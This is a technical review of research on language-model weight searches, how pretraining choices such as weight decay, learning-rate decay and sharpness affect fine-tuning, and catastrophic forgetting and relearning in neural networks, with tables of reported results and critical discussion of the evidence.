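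In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues replaced blind guessing with a more systematic search. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict which untested change looks most promising, and tests that one next. Since this works best with few variables, they only allowed changes that combine 64 random directions, and they let the search choose the size of the change as well. It tested 200 candidates per run, against 1,000 for RandOpt. The table gives average accuracy on held-out questions, in per cent, for Qwen2.5 models:

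| Task and model size | Original | RandOpt, best copy | Bayesian search, best copy | RandOpt, vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 0.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.8 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 53.6 |

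Single copies gained at most 9 points, and on MATH-500 they did slightly worse than the original. Most of the improvement on Countdown came from voting, except in the smallest model. The Bayesian search was more efficient than RandOpt, but it was also better at finding candidates that scored well on the selection questions by chance. In one GSM8K run, accuracy on those questions kept climbing to 88% among the top candidates, while accuracy on the test questions levelled off at about 68%. Increasing the selection set from 200 to 1,000 questions raised the best run from 71.0% to 73.5%.

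One of the ten Countdown runs found a single copy of the 3-billion-parameter model that scored 34.5% on held-out questions, compared with 15.5% for the original model and an average of 19.7% over all ten runs. Later searches never found that region of weights again, even within the same 64 directions. A much better setting of the weights therefore exists at the distances RandOpt explores, but it was too rare to find reliably. Cendra and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the differences between the two methods are mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

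Gan and Isola's own single copies did somewhat better. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best copy raised GSM8K from 58.8% to 67.9% and MATH-500 from 43.2% to 48.5%, about half and a third of the gains from voting, respectively. They also briefly trained the original model on worked answers from its 50 best copies, which raised it to 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the committee's 76.4%. Once the search had supplied these answers, gradient descent took only ten steps from the original weights to reach a good single setting that random noise had not found.

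The strongest evidence for nearby solutions comes from Gröger and colleagues, who repeated the random search on GSM8K with 18 models and without voting. They made 300 noisy copies of each model at each of several noise sizes, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 questions, and tested these on 64 others. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 points on those 64. They found experts for 12 of the 18 models.

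The experts were very unevenly distributed. On average, 20% of the selected copies qualified, but the figure was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, and no more than 3% for ten of the models. With only 64 questions, a few copies could gain 10 points by luck, so the low figures mean little, but luck can't plausibly explain 87%. Nor did experts simply become more common with size, since a model with 27 billion parameters had 12%. (A fixed margin of 10 points is harder to reach for a model that already scores well.)

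Format is a more serious alternative explanation than luck. A gain of 10 points is smaller than the 19 points that Gan and Isola attributed to format for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Gröger and colleagues found that the experts and a trained shift adapter tended to solve the same additional problems, with an overlap 1.36 times what chance would produce. This suggests that noise and training have partly the same effect, but that effect could be correcting the format.

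Random search did much worse on the nine simple behaviours, finding an expert in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It never found one for answering in French or writing like a pirate, although a trained shift adapter made progress on both. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the width of the solution region, which they measured by rescaling and rotating a trained shift until it lost half its effect. The search found experts in none of the combinations in the narrowest quarter and in 17% of those in the widest quarter. A random search can therefore miss a solution because its region is narrow, even if training would reach it with a small change.

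## Does a lower pretraining loss make a language model easier to adapt?

A much lower pretraining loss usually makes a language model easier to adapt. But among models of the same size, several choices that lower the pretraining loss also lower the score after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss here means the loss on held-out text of the kind used in pretraining, not the starting loss on the new task, which these studies mostly don't report.

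### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, the update rule that most language models use, each gradient step comes with a second one:

new weights = weights after the gradient step − γλ × old weights,

where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, by default 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained language models with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, six of which required written-out reasoning.

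The clearest reversal came from OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on 140 tokens per parameter. That is seven times the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, but developers often train small models on more than that amount because it makes them better.

| Weight decay | Validation loss after pretraining | Rank after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 3 |
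| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 2 |

These values of λ shrink weights at very different rates. At the peak learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that receives no further gradient updates loses about 63% of its size in 25,000 steps if λ is 0.1, 8,300 steps if it is 0.3 and 2,500 steps if it is 1.0. The run lasts about 100,000 steps.

With 20 tokens per parameter, a λ of 0.5 or 0.6 gave the best pretraining loss in three groups of models, while 1.0 was best for fine-tuning. In the fourth group, whose models had 4 billion parameters, 1.0 was best for both, but Han and colleagues tested only three values of λ for that group. When they varied the fine-tuning settings for one group, models pretrained with a higher λ still did better.

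The evidence is weaker for the model at 140 tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues report no repeated pretraining runs, so chance differences between runs could affect the ranking. They also took the model with λ = 0.1 from an earlier study and trained the others themselves, so the models may differ in more than weight decay.

Han and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by making information easier to read from the hidden states. Linear classifiers could identify the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from models trained with more weight decay, and models that did well on this test also tended to do well after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might then need to build fewer new features. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

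### Constant learning rates

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, because large steps keep the weights bouncing around the low ground and smaller ones let them settle. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens without this decay. They compared four schedules, which all raise the rate to 0.0003 over the first 1,000 steps:

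- Linear: the rate then falls in a straight line.
- Cosine: it falls along a smooth curve, slowly at first and at the end.
- Warmup-stable-decay: it stays constant for most of training and falls in the last quarter.
- Warmup-stable-only: it stays constant to the end.

Each of the first three schedules had two versions, one ending at a tenth of the peak learning rate and one at zero. Yano and colleagues then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions and averaged its scores on AlpacaEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

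| Parameters | Loss, constant rate | Lowest loss with decay | Fine-tuned average, constant rate | Best fine-tuned average with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.431 | 2.360 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion | 2.119 | 1.992 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

So the constant rate made the validation loss worse by 0.071 and 0.127, but improved the fine-tuned average by 0.3 and 1.1 points.

These gains are small, and Yano and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA each have only about 800 questions, which alone gives the difference between two models' averages a standard error of up to about one point, though probably somewhat less because the models answer the same questions. Variation between training runs adds to that error. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the two versions of warmup-stable-decay had almost the same pretraining loss, 2.364 and 2.360, but their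 fine-tuned averages differed by a full point. A gain of 0.3 could easily be noise. The gain of 1.1 is larger than the spread among all six schedules with decay at that size, but it could still be partly luck.

The consistency of the result is better evidence than any single gain. The constant rate also came first, by 0.7 points, when Yano and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. If the schedule made no difference, a particular one of the seven schedules would come first in all three tests about once in 343 times. The constant rate also came first in three tests with an extra stage of training on higher-quality data ("mid-training"), by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

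A bias shared by all the tests could also produce this consistency. One possible source is AlpacaEval, because Yano and colleagues used it to choose each model's fine-tuning learning rate, and it compared each model with one pretrained at a constant learning rate. But the constant rate still leads in all three tests without mid-training when AlpacaEval is left out.

TruthfulQA is a more serious concern. It penalises models for repeating falsehoods that people commonly write, so a model that predicts human text less well may have an advantage. The 1-billion-parameter models outscored the 8-billion-parameter models on it under all seven schedules. Without TruthfulQA, the constant rate falls slightly behind at 1 billion parameters, but it still leads by 0.6 points at 8 billion and by 0.9 in the 2-trillion-token test.

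The results also vary widely between benchmarks. After mid-training, the 8-billion-parameter model with the lowest loss (1.907) scored 2.5 points lower on average after fine-tuning than the constant-rate model (2.009). That gap comes entirely from GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, where the lower-loss model scored 34.5 and the constant-rate model 54.7. On the other six benchmarks, the lower-loss model was ahead by half a point on average. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 53.9 on GSM8K and the constant-rate model 52.8, although with eight worked examples in the prompt instead of one. Fine-tuning might therefore have damaged the lower-loss model's mathematical ability, or only its ability to answer in the right format from a single example.

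### Loss potential

Part of the loss gap between constant and decaying schedules may be temporary. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) studies continued pretraining, in which a model goes on predicting text but the text comes from a new source. It starts from a formula for the loss during ordinary pretraining:

L = L₀ + A × S₁^−α − C × S₂.

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so the second term shrinks as training goes on. S₂ measures how far the learning rate has fallen. A cut of size Δ adds Δ to S₂ at that step, 0.999Δ at the next, 0.999²Δ at the one after, and so on, for a total of 1,000Δ. L₀, A, C and α are fitted constants.

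Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to zero therefore eventually adds 0.3 to S₂, which lowers the loss, whether the rate is lowered at the end of pretraining or later. If a model finishes pretraining with a high learning rate, this drop in loss is still available, and it is called loss potential. A model whose rate has already reached zero has no loss potential left, and raising the rate again reduces S₂, so by this formula the loss rises before it can fall.

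The study found that models with higher loss potential reach a lower validation loss after continued pretraining, and it recommends that developers release such versions for others to adapt, as Yano and colleagues report. The finding also gives a partial explanation of Yano and colleagues' own results. Their fine-tuning ended with a learning rate of zero, so the constant-rate models could have gained the benefit of decay at that stage. That would explain why these models caught up with the others, but not why they overtook them.

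### Catastrophic overtraining

More pretraining can also lower a model's score after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. The untuned model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 points lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It scored about the same as a fine-tuned copy with half as much pretraining.

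Springer and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each copy and repeated the fine-tuning three times, so noise in fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation. But all the copies came from a single pretraining run, so later copies had seen more data, and the pretraining learning rate was also lower by then.

To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own learning-rate schedule ending at zero. They first added random noise to the weights. Noise of a given size increased the pretraining loss by an amount that grew steadily with the length of pretraining. With enough noise, the loss of the noisy model first fell as pretraining got longer and then rose, because this increase eventually outweighed the improvement in the original model. With more noise, the loss started rising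 after less pretraining.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices in turn and learns the features of its task one by one, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But if every weight then receives noise with standard deviation γ, having that feature adds 2dγ²s to the loss. The net benefit is

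s² − 2dγ²s = s(s − 2dγ²),

so any feature weaker than 2dγ² does more harm than good once the noise arrives. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that limit is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, while one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Since strong features come first, longer training eventually adds only features that are too weak to survive the noise.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the small models. At a fixed learning rate, it raised the pretraining loss more in models with more pretraining, and higher rates raised it more than lower ones. At high enough rates, longer pretraining sometimes also led to a higher loss on the new task.

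Tuning the learning rate removed part of the effect. When Springer and colleagues used the best rate for each new task, very long pretraining harmed performance on the new task for only two of six datasets, but it still harmed performance on the old task for four. A lower rate could protect the old skills for longer, but the model then learned the new task less well. Tuning is enough if the best rate falls quickly as pretraining continues, because both losses then keep improving. If the rate falls slowly, the model keeps getting better at the new task but forgets more of the old one.

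The simplified model has the same split. In its ideal form, fine-tuning can't change a feature that pretraining left at zero, so more pretraining only increases what the model can learn from the new task. All the harm is to the old task, because fine-tuning can now disturb more of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Why sharper models forget more

Sharpness offers a common explanation for overtraining and for the harm from learning-rate decay. After long pretraining, the slope of the pretraining loss is small, so what matters when the weights move is mostly the curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the approximation

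rise in the old loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

This is the ½cd² of the two-weight trough, applied to the task the model already knows. Moving twice as far does four times the damage, and a model with half the curvature can move about 1.4 times as far for the same damage. The approximation holds only for small moves. The relevant curvature is in the direction that fine-tuning takes, and nobody knows that direction during pretraining.

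Learning-rate decay can increase sharpness because, as Cohen and colleagues found, gradient descent tends to keep sharpness near or below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If η falls to a tenth, that limit rises tenfold. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this effect in saved copies of five language models in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Calculating sharpness exactly required too much computation, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, had a long phase at a constant learning rate. Their sharpness stayed level during that phase and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. The amount SmolLM3 forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

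Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models are harder to explain by decay alone, because all of them ended at a learning rate of zero and those with more pretraining were still more fragile. But a longer schedule also spends more steps at low rates, so that experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from that of token count.

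Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at several learning rates. At the same training loss on the new data, models fine-tuned at higher rates had forgotten more. Their explanation is that as a single step gets longer, the model's internal representations change in proportion, but the loss falls by less and less for each extra bit of movement. For example, if the loss is ½x² and x starts at 1, a step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375, and a step of 1 lowers it by only 0.5. Several small steps therefore achieve the same improvement while changing the representations less. Copies of a model from later in pretraining, which are sharper, behaved as if the fine-tuning rate were higher. This fits the trough, where progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature.

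Rofin and colleagues argue that the extra forgetting isn't simply due to the weights moving further, because all the models reached the same training loss. But models with equal losses can lie at very different distances from their starting weights, and they compare internal representations instead of measuring that distance. The models fine-tuned at higher learning rates may have forgotten more because their weights moved further.

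### Training for low sharpness

Watts and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by pretraining models to be less sharp. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which changes each training step:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a short distance uphill.
2. Compute the gradient again at that point.
3. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient.

This favours weights where the loss stays low even after a small harmful change to them. It also roughly doubles the compute needed for training, because each step needs two gradients.

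Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters, fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates, and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. When a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with the standard method, even though the loss before fine-tuning was similar or worse with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining.

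SAM might have reduced forgetting only because it slowed pretraining and so kept the models from being overtrained. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing models with equal pretraining losses, and the SAM models still forgot less. This is the strongest evidence that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they keep their skills during fine-tuning.

Two simpler changes also helped, namely raising the peak learning rate and shortening the period over which it decayed. Decaying it over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period Watts and colleagues tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. In a larger test, they used SAM to train an OLMo-2-1B model on 50 billion tokens, after it had already trained on 4 trillion. Compared with the standard method, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics,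 and reduced the loss of skill by 40% when they rounded the weights to 4 bits each to save memory.

### Does low sharpness help a model learn?

A model that keeps its old skills well doesn't necessarily learn new ones well. The two 2026 studies of learning-rate decay disagree about how sharpness affects learning. Yano and colleagues write that flatter regions of the loss landscape make a model more adaptable. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more plastic, meaning that they learn new skills and forget old ones faster.

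The one-unit network that learns to double its input shows why both can seem right. It learned much faster from (10, 0.1), where the sum of the curvatures is 100, than from (1, 1), where the sum is 2. But it forgets equally from both starting points, because once it doubles its input, its loss on the old task of returning the input unchanged is 0.5 either way. The sharper network has 50 times the curvature, but its weights move a much shorter distance. Sharpness alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a model learns or how much it forgets.

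Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured after fine-tuning:

| Study | Change in pretraining | Learning the new task | Keeping old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | More weight decay | Better | Usually higher scores, but sometimes a larger drop |
| Yano and colleagues | No learning-rate decay | Slightly better on AlpacaEval without mid-training | MMLU slightly below the best schedule with decay |
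| Springer and colleagues | More tokens | Sometimes worse | Often worse |
| Watts and colleagues | Lower sharpness | Held equal | Better |
| Rofin and colleagues | Learning-rate decay | Test scores not studied | Worse |

The evidence that low sharpness protects old skills is fairly good, because Watts and colleagues held learning equal and deliberately varied the sharpness. The evidence that low sharpness improves learning is much weaker. Yano and colleagues measured the sum of the curvatures in all directions, which was two to three times as high in models with decay. Across the 1-billion-parameter models, this sum had a correlation of −0.709 with the average score after fine-tuning. With only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The schedule also changed other properties of the models, including their loss potential.

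None of these experiments shows that the model with the better score started closer to a solution. Han and colleagues and Yano and colleagues compare scores at the end of fine-tuning, and neither group reports how far the weights moved or how many steps each model needed to reach a given loss. The model with the better score may even have moved further. Among the 1-billion-parameter models of Yano and colleagues, the constant-rate model did best with a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0003, while all six models with decay did best with 0.0001. A higher learning rate doesn't always move the weights further overall, but this result fits the idea that low sharpness lets a model move further without losing what it learned in pretraining. If so, the constant-rate model would have done better because it tolerates larger changes to its weights, rather than because it started closer to a solution.

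### Larger differences in loss

The reversals all involve fairly small differences in pretraining loss, of about 0.01 to 0.13 in the weight-decay and constant-rate experiments. Across larger differences, the model with the lower loss usually wins. The 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models of Yano and colleagues show this well, because they had the same schedules and evaluations. These are the results for the constant-rate models after mid-training:

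| | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss before fine-tuning | 2.335 | 2.009 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 29.0 | 54.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 22.7 | 36.4 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 21.8 | 40.2 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 23.1 | 31.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.8 | 43.4 |

The larger model scored higher on all six benchmarks, by more than 7 points on every one except TruthfulQA. (AlpacaEval is left out because each model was compared against a different opponent.) The larger model had more parameters and more training data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its lower loss. But anyone choosing between these two models on pretraining loss alone would have picked the one that scored higher.

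Models with lower pretraining loss also tend to have better fine-tuned scores within the groups that Han and colleagues trained, although no group has more than ten models and the correlations are unstable. At 140 tokens per parameter, raising the weight decay from 0.3 to 1.0 worsened both the pretraining loss and the fine-tuned score. Han and colleagues expect that in very large models trained for very long, the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity.

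Overtraining may also be less of a problem for larger models, or may begin later. Springer and colleagues found no sign of it in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, although the 1-billion-parameter model had already declined by that point. The larger model had seen only about a seventh as many tokens per parameter, so it might still decline with more training.

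## After a network forgets a task, does it stay near the old solution?

A network that has forgotten a task often keeps much of what it learned, and brief retraining can restore the skill. Fast relearning is good evidence that some knowledge of the task survived, but weaker evidence that the weights are still close to the old solution, because a network can relearn quickly for other reasons.

A forgotten task resembles a shifted task because the network now has a high loss on it. But with a forgotten task, researchers already have one solution, the weights from before the network forgot.

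### Catastrophic forgetting and relearning savings

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a network's performance on an old task when it trains on a new one. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed it on overlap. The same weights store many associations, so changing them to store a new one can damage the old ones.

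The score after forgetting doesn't show how much is left. Human memory poses the same problem, because people who can't recall a list may still learn it faster the second time. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this with savings, the share of the original learning time that relearning saves:

savings = (n₁ − n₂) / n₁,

where n₁ is the number of repetitions (or training steps) needed the first time and n₂ the number needed the second time. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, learning a list took 30.8 repetitions on average and relearning it 20 minutes later took 16.3, a saving of 47%. With a gap of 31 days, the figures were 29.4 and 28.2, a saving of only 4%.

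Murre and Chessa (2022) prove in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* that savings doesn't depend on how strongly a person first learned the material. But savings does depend on anything else that makes relearning easier, which matters more for neural networks. Hetherington and Seidenberg first applied the measure to neural networks in 1989.

### Retraining on part of an old task

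More surprisingly, Hinton and Plaut (1987) had found two years earlier, in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, that retraining a network on some of what it had forgotten also improved its memory of the rest. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, each ten bits long, until it had learned them all. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. At first, its memory improved almost as much for the pairs they left out as for the pairs they retrained, even when they retrained just ten. Since the pairs were random, the network couldn't have worked out one from another.

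Their explanation is that the network stores each pair across many weights, so retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, with no hidden units and random noise added to its weights. If the inputs are random zeros and ones, retraining on one pair improves any other pair by about a quarter as much as it improves the retrained pair. With 50 pairs in the retraining set, a pair outside it improves by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, while a pair inside it improves by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. The outside pair therefore improves 0.94 times as much as the inside pair, although this ratio falls as retraining continues.

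Hinton and Plaut's analysis showed that the old pairs can recover together from any distance, although they had initially thought this would happen only near the old solution. In the simpler network, doubling the noise doubles every error and every correction but leaves the directions of the corrections unchanged. The recovery depends on the noise being equally likely to point in any direction. This exact scaling doesn't hold in deeper networks, but the result shows that such recovery alone isn't evidence that a network is still near the old solution.

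### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a similar test to find out whether a language model had lost its knowledge or only the ability to use it. They invented biographies with six facts per person, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a model in three stages:

1. Pretrain it on statements about 100,000 people.
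2. Fine-tune it to answer questions about the same people.
3. Fine-tune it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

The second stage teaches the model to answer questions but adds no new facts. In the third stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To test whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from throughout training, fine-tuned each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the third stage recovered to nearly 100%, and copies from the end to 96%. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts. (The 10% counts only the first token of each answer, while the recovered scores require the whole answer, so this difference in marking can't explain the recovery.)

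Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They also found that the weight changes in the first 150 steps lay in nearly the same set of directions as those from the second stage, and concluded that these steps mostly undid what the model had learned in that stage. However, two changes can share a set of directions without one reversing the other. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, which fits their finding that these layers matter for alignment. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

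This is strong evidence that the facts survived, but weak evidence that the model stayed near the old solution. Half of the old questions cover the equivalent of 50,000 people, so the recovery took a lot of training. A copy saved at the end of pretraining would also have the facts, but would never have learned to answer the questions. It might reach the same score after the same retraining. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model that forgot the task was any closer to the question-answering solution than this copy.

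### Recovery without the old data

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced forgetting that partly reversed itself. They pretrained a model on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, with a different list of possible answers for each set. For example, people in A came from a different list of cities than people in B. They then fine-tuned the model only on new people whose answers came from B's lists. Accuracy on A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both sets of lists, accuracy on A and B declined slowly throughout.

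This happens because all the questions have a similar form, so a correction for one new person also affects the model's answers about everyone else. Early in fine-tuning, these corrections all favour B's answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question about someone in A is Boston, and the model gives Boston a logit of 5 and Lima, which is on B's list, a logit of 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the logit of every answer on B's list, Lima's rises to 6 and the model answers Lima. Subtracting 4 from those logits makes the model answer Boston again.

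The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, the part of the hidden state that identifies the person therefore becomes a smaller share of the whole. If that part has length 3 and the shared part, perpendicular to it, has length 4, the total length is 5 and the personal part is 0.6 of it. If the shared part grows to 40, the personal part falls to 0.07 of the total. At first this helps with the new people, because the model's guesses about them individually are wrong. Once the model has learned their facts, the shared shift interferes, and training reduces it. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

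Subtracting the average change in the logits of A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. This kind of forgetting is therefore mostly a constant shift, much like the one Gröger and colleagues trained on purpose.

Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked its accuracy on general facts it already knew. That accuracy recovered when the new facts were arbitrary facts about invented people, but never when they were the makers of real products. The type of product gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

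This is more direct evidence about the old solution than a relearning test, because a simple change to the weights recovers the facts without retraining. It suggests that only a few directions in the weights had to change for the model to reach a solution. The model may still have been far from that solution in straight-line distance, since the strongest direction is by definition the largest single part of the change. Removing that direction also made the model worse at the new facts, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

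### Anticipatory recovery in cyclic training

A network can also begin to recover its performance on old data before it sees that data again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, on 100 news articles. They went through the articles five times in the same order, taking ten gradient steps on each article every time. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until training reached about the sixtieth article, and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had regained more than half of what it had forgotten. This didn't happen when Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles on each pass.

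They measure this anticipatory recovery as

recovery score = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the model last trained on it).

For example, if the loss on an article is 1 just after training on it, rises to 3, and falls to 1.8 before the network trains on it again, the score is (3 − 1.8) / (3 − 1) = 0.6.

Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models trained from random weights recovered less strongly, and the effect was noticeable only with at least 8 layers and hidden states of at least 512 numbers. The fixed order also lowered the average loss on each article just before training on it, which is the loss summed to compute prequential code length. From the second pass on, this average was 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling for the 1-billion-parameter model. The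 gap between the two orders was 0.25 for the 410-million-parameter model and between 0.37 and 0.48 for the three larger ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles more similarly, so training on one also helps with the next. Training on an article lowers the loss on those just before it as well as those just after, so the model isn't predicting which article comes next.

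They reproduced the effect in a toy model with a slowly changing matrix P and a quickly changing vector w. In the simplest version, the loss on article i is

½‖P xᵢ − w‖²,

where xᵢ is a fixed random vector that stands for the article. Each step first moves P xᵢ slightly towards w, which still holds the solution for the previous article, and then sets w equal to P xᵢ. Every step thus draws the solutions for two neighbouring articles together. In a slightly different version, Yang and colleagues found that the solutions gradually arranged themselves in a ring. The weights of the last layer of Pythia-1B followed a similar path. Seen along the three directions in which they varied most, they traced a helix with one turn per pass, so they moved back towards their earlier position as each article approached.

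The repeating order of the articles brings the network back towards an old solution, though it may not have gone far in the first place. When Yang and colleagues compared the full sets of weights at different points in training, they all pointed in almost the same direction, whether or not the model had just forgotten a given article. They had to subtract a running average to see any structure. Recovery still occurred when 20 fixed articles alternated with 20 to 100 new ones, so the articles don't have to form a perfect cycle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image models.

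### Long sequences with recurring data

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how long a network retains something useful from an old task. They trained an image network to recognise five classes of pictures, then trained it on a series of other classes with scrambled pixels. Its accuracy on the first task collapsed, but one pass of retraining on that task brought it back to a high level. This retrained accuracy fell only slowly as the number of intervening tasks grew. When the first task recurred regularly, the retrained accuracy tended to rise, and it rose faster when the task recurred more often.

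Lesort and colleagues then introduced SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning), a way to generate long sequences of tasks with recurring data. Each task uses a random selection of classes, and the network is tested on all of them. If each task has 2 of 10 classes, a given class returns every five tasks on average. On MNIST, the network seemed to learn nothing lasting over the first few tasks, but over hundreds of tasks its accuracy in most versions approached that of a network trained on all the classes together. The most reliable version used plain gradient descent and prevented each task from changing the output scores of absent classes.

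Accuracy depended heavily on how often a class returned. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the network reached over 40% accuracy on classes that returned more than once every ten tasks. On classes with a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 of appearing in a task, the widest network tested scored 32.0% and the narrowest scored 15.4%. On classes ten times rarer, the widest scored only 1.6%.

The network can accumulate knowledge in this way without staying near an old solution between a class's appearances. Each time a class returns, the network trains on it again, and with frequent returns the sequence becomes similar to ordinary shuffled training. The experiment with scrambled pictures is a better test of what the network retains. But Lesort and colleagues report its results relative to the network's accuracy when it first learned the task, which doesn't show how well a network that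 had never learned the task would do after the same retraining.

### Controls for relearning tests

That missing comparison matters because other tasks can teach features that are useful for the forgotten one. Training on many tasks can also make a network quicker or slower to learn in general. Suppose a network learns a task in 1,000 steps, forgets it while training on others, and relearns it in 300, for savings of 70%. If a network trained only on the other tasks learns this one in 400 steps, most of those savings come from the other tasks. Relative to this control, the original network saves only (400 − 300) / 400 = 25%.

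*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) uses a second network as a control, trained on the same sequence with one task left out. It finds that, except for the first few tasks, networks lose about the same share of what they gained from a task in their internal features as in their outputs. Internal features can seem to survive better than they do because later tasks keep adding knowledge that is useful for the old one.

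*Lost but not erased* (2026) used stricter controls to measure how much of a forgotten task remains. Its speech model learned German, switched to another language and then relearned German, reaching 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered German. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from a third language, so most of the advantage came from having learned German rather than from having learned an extra language. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers.

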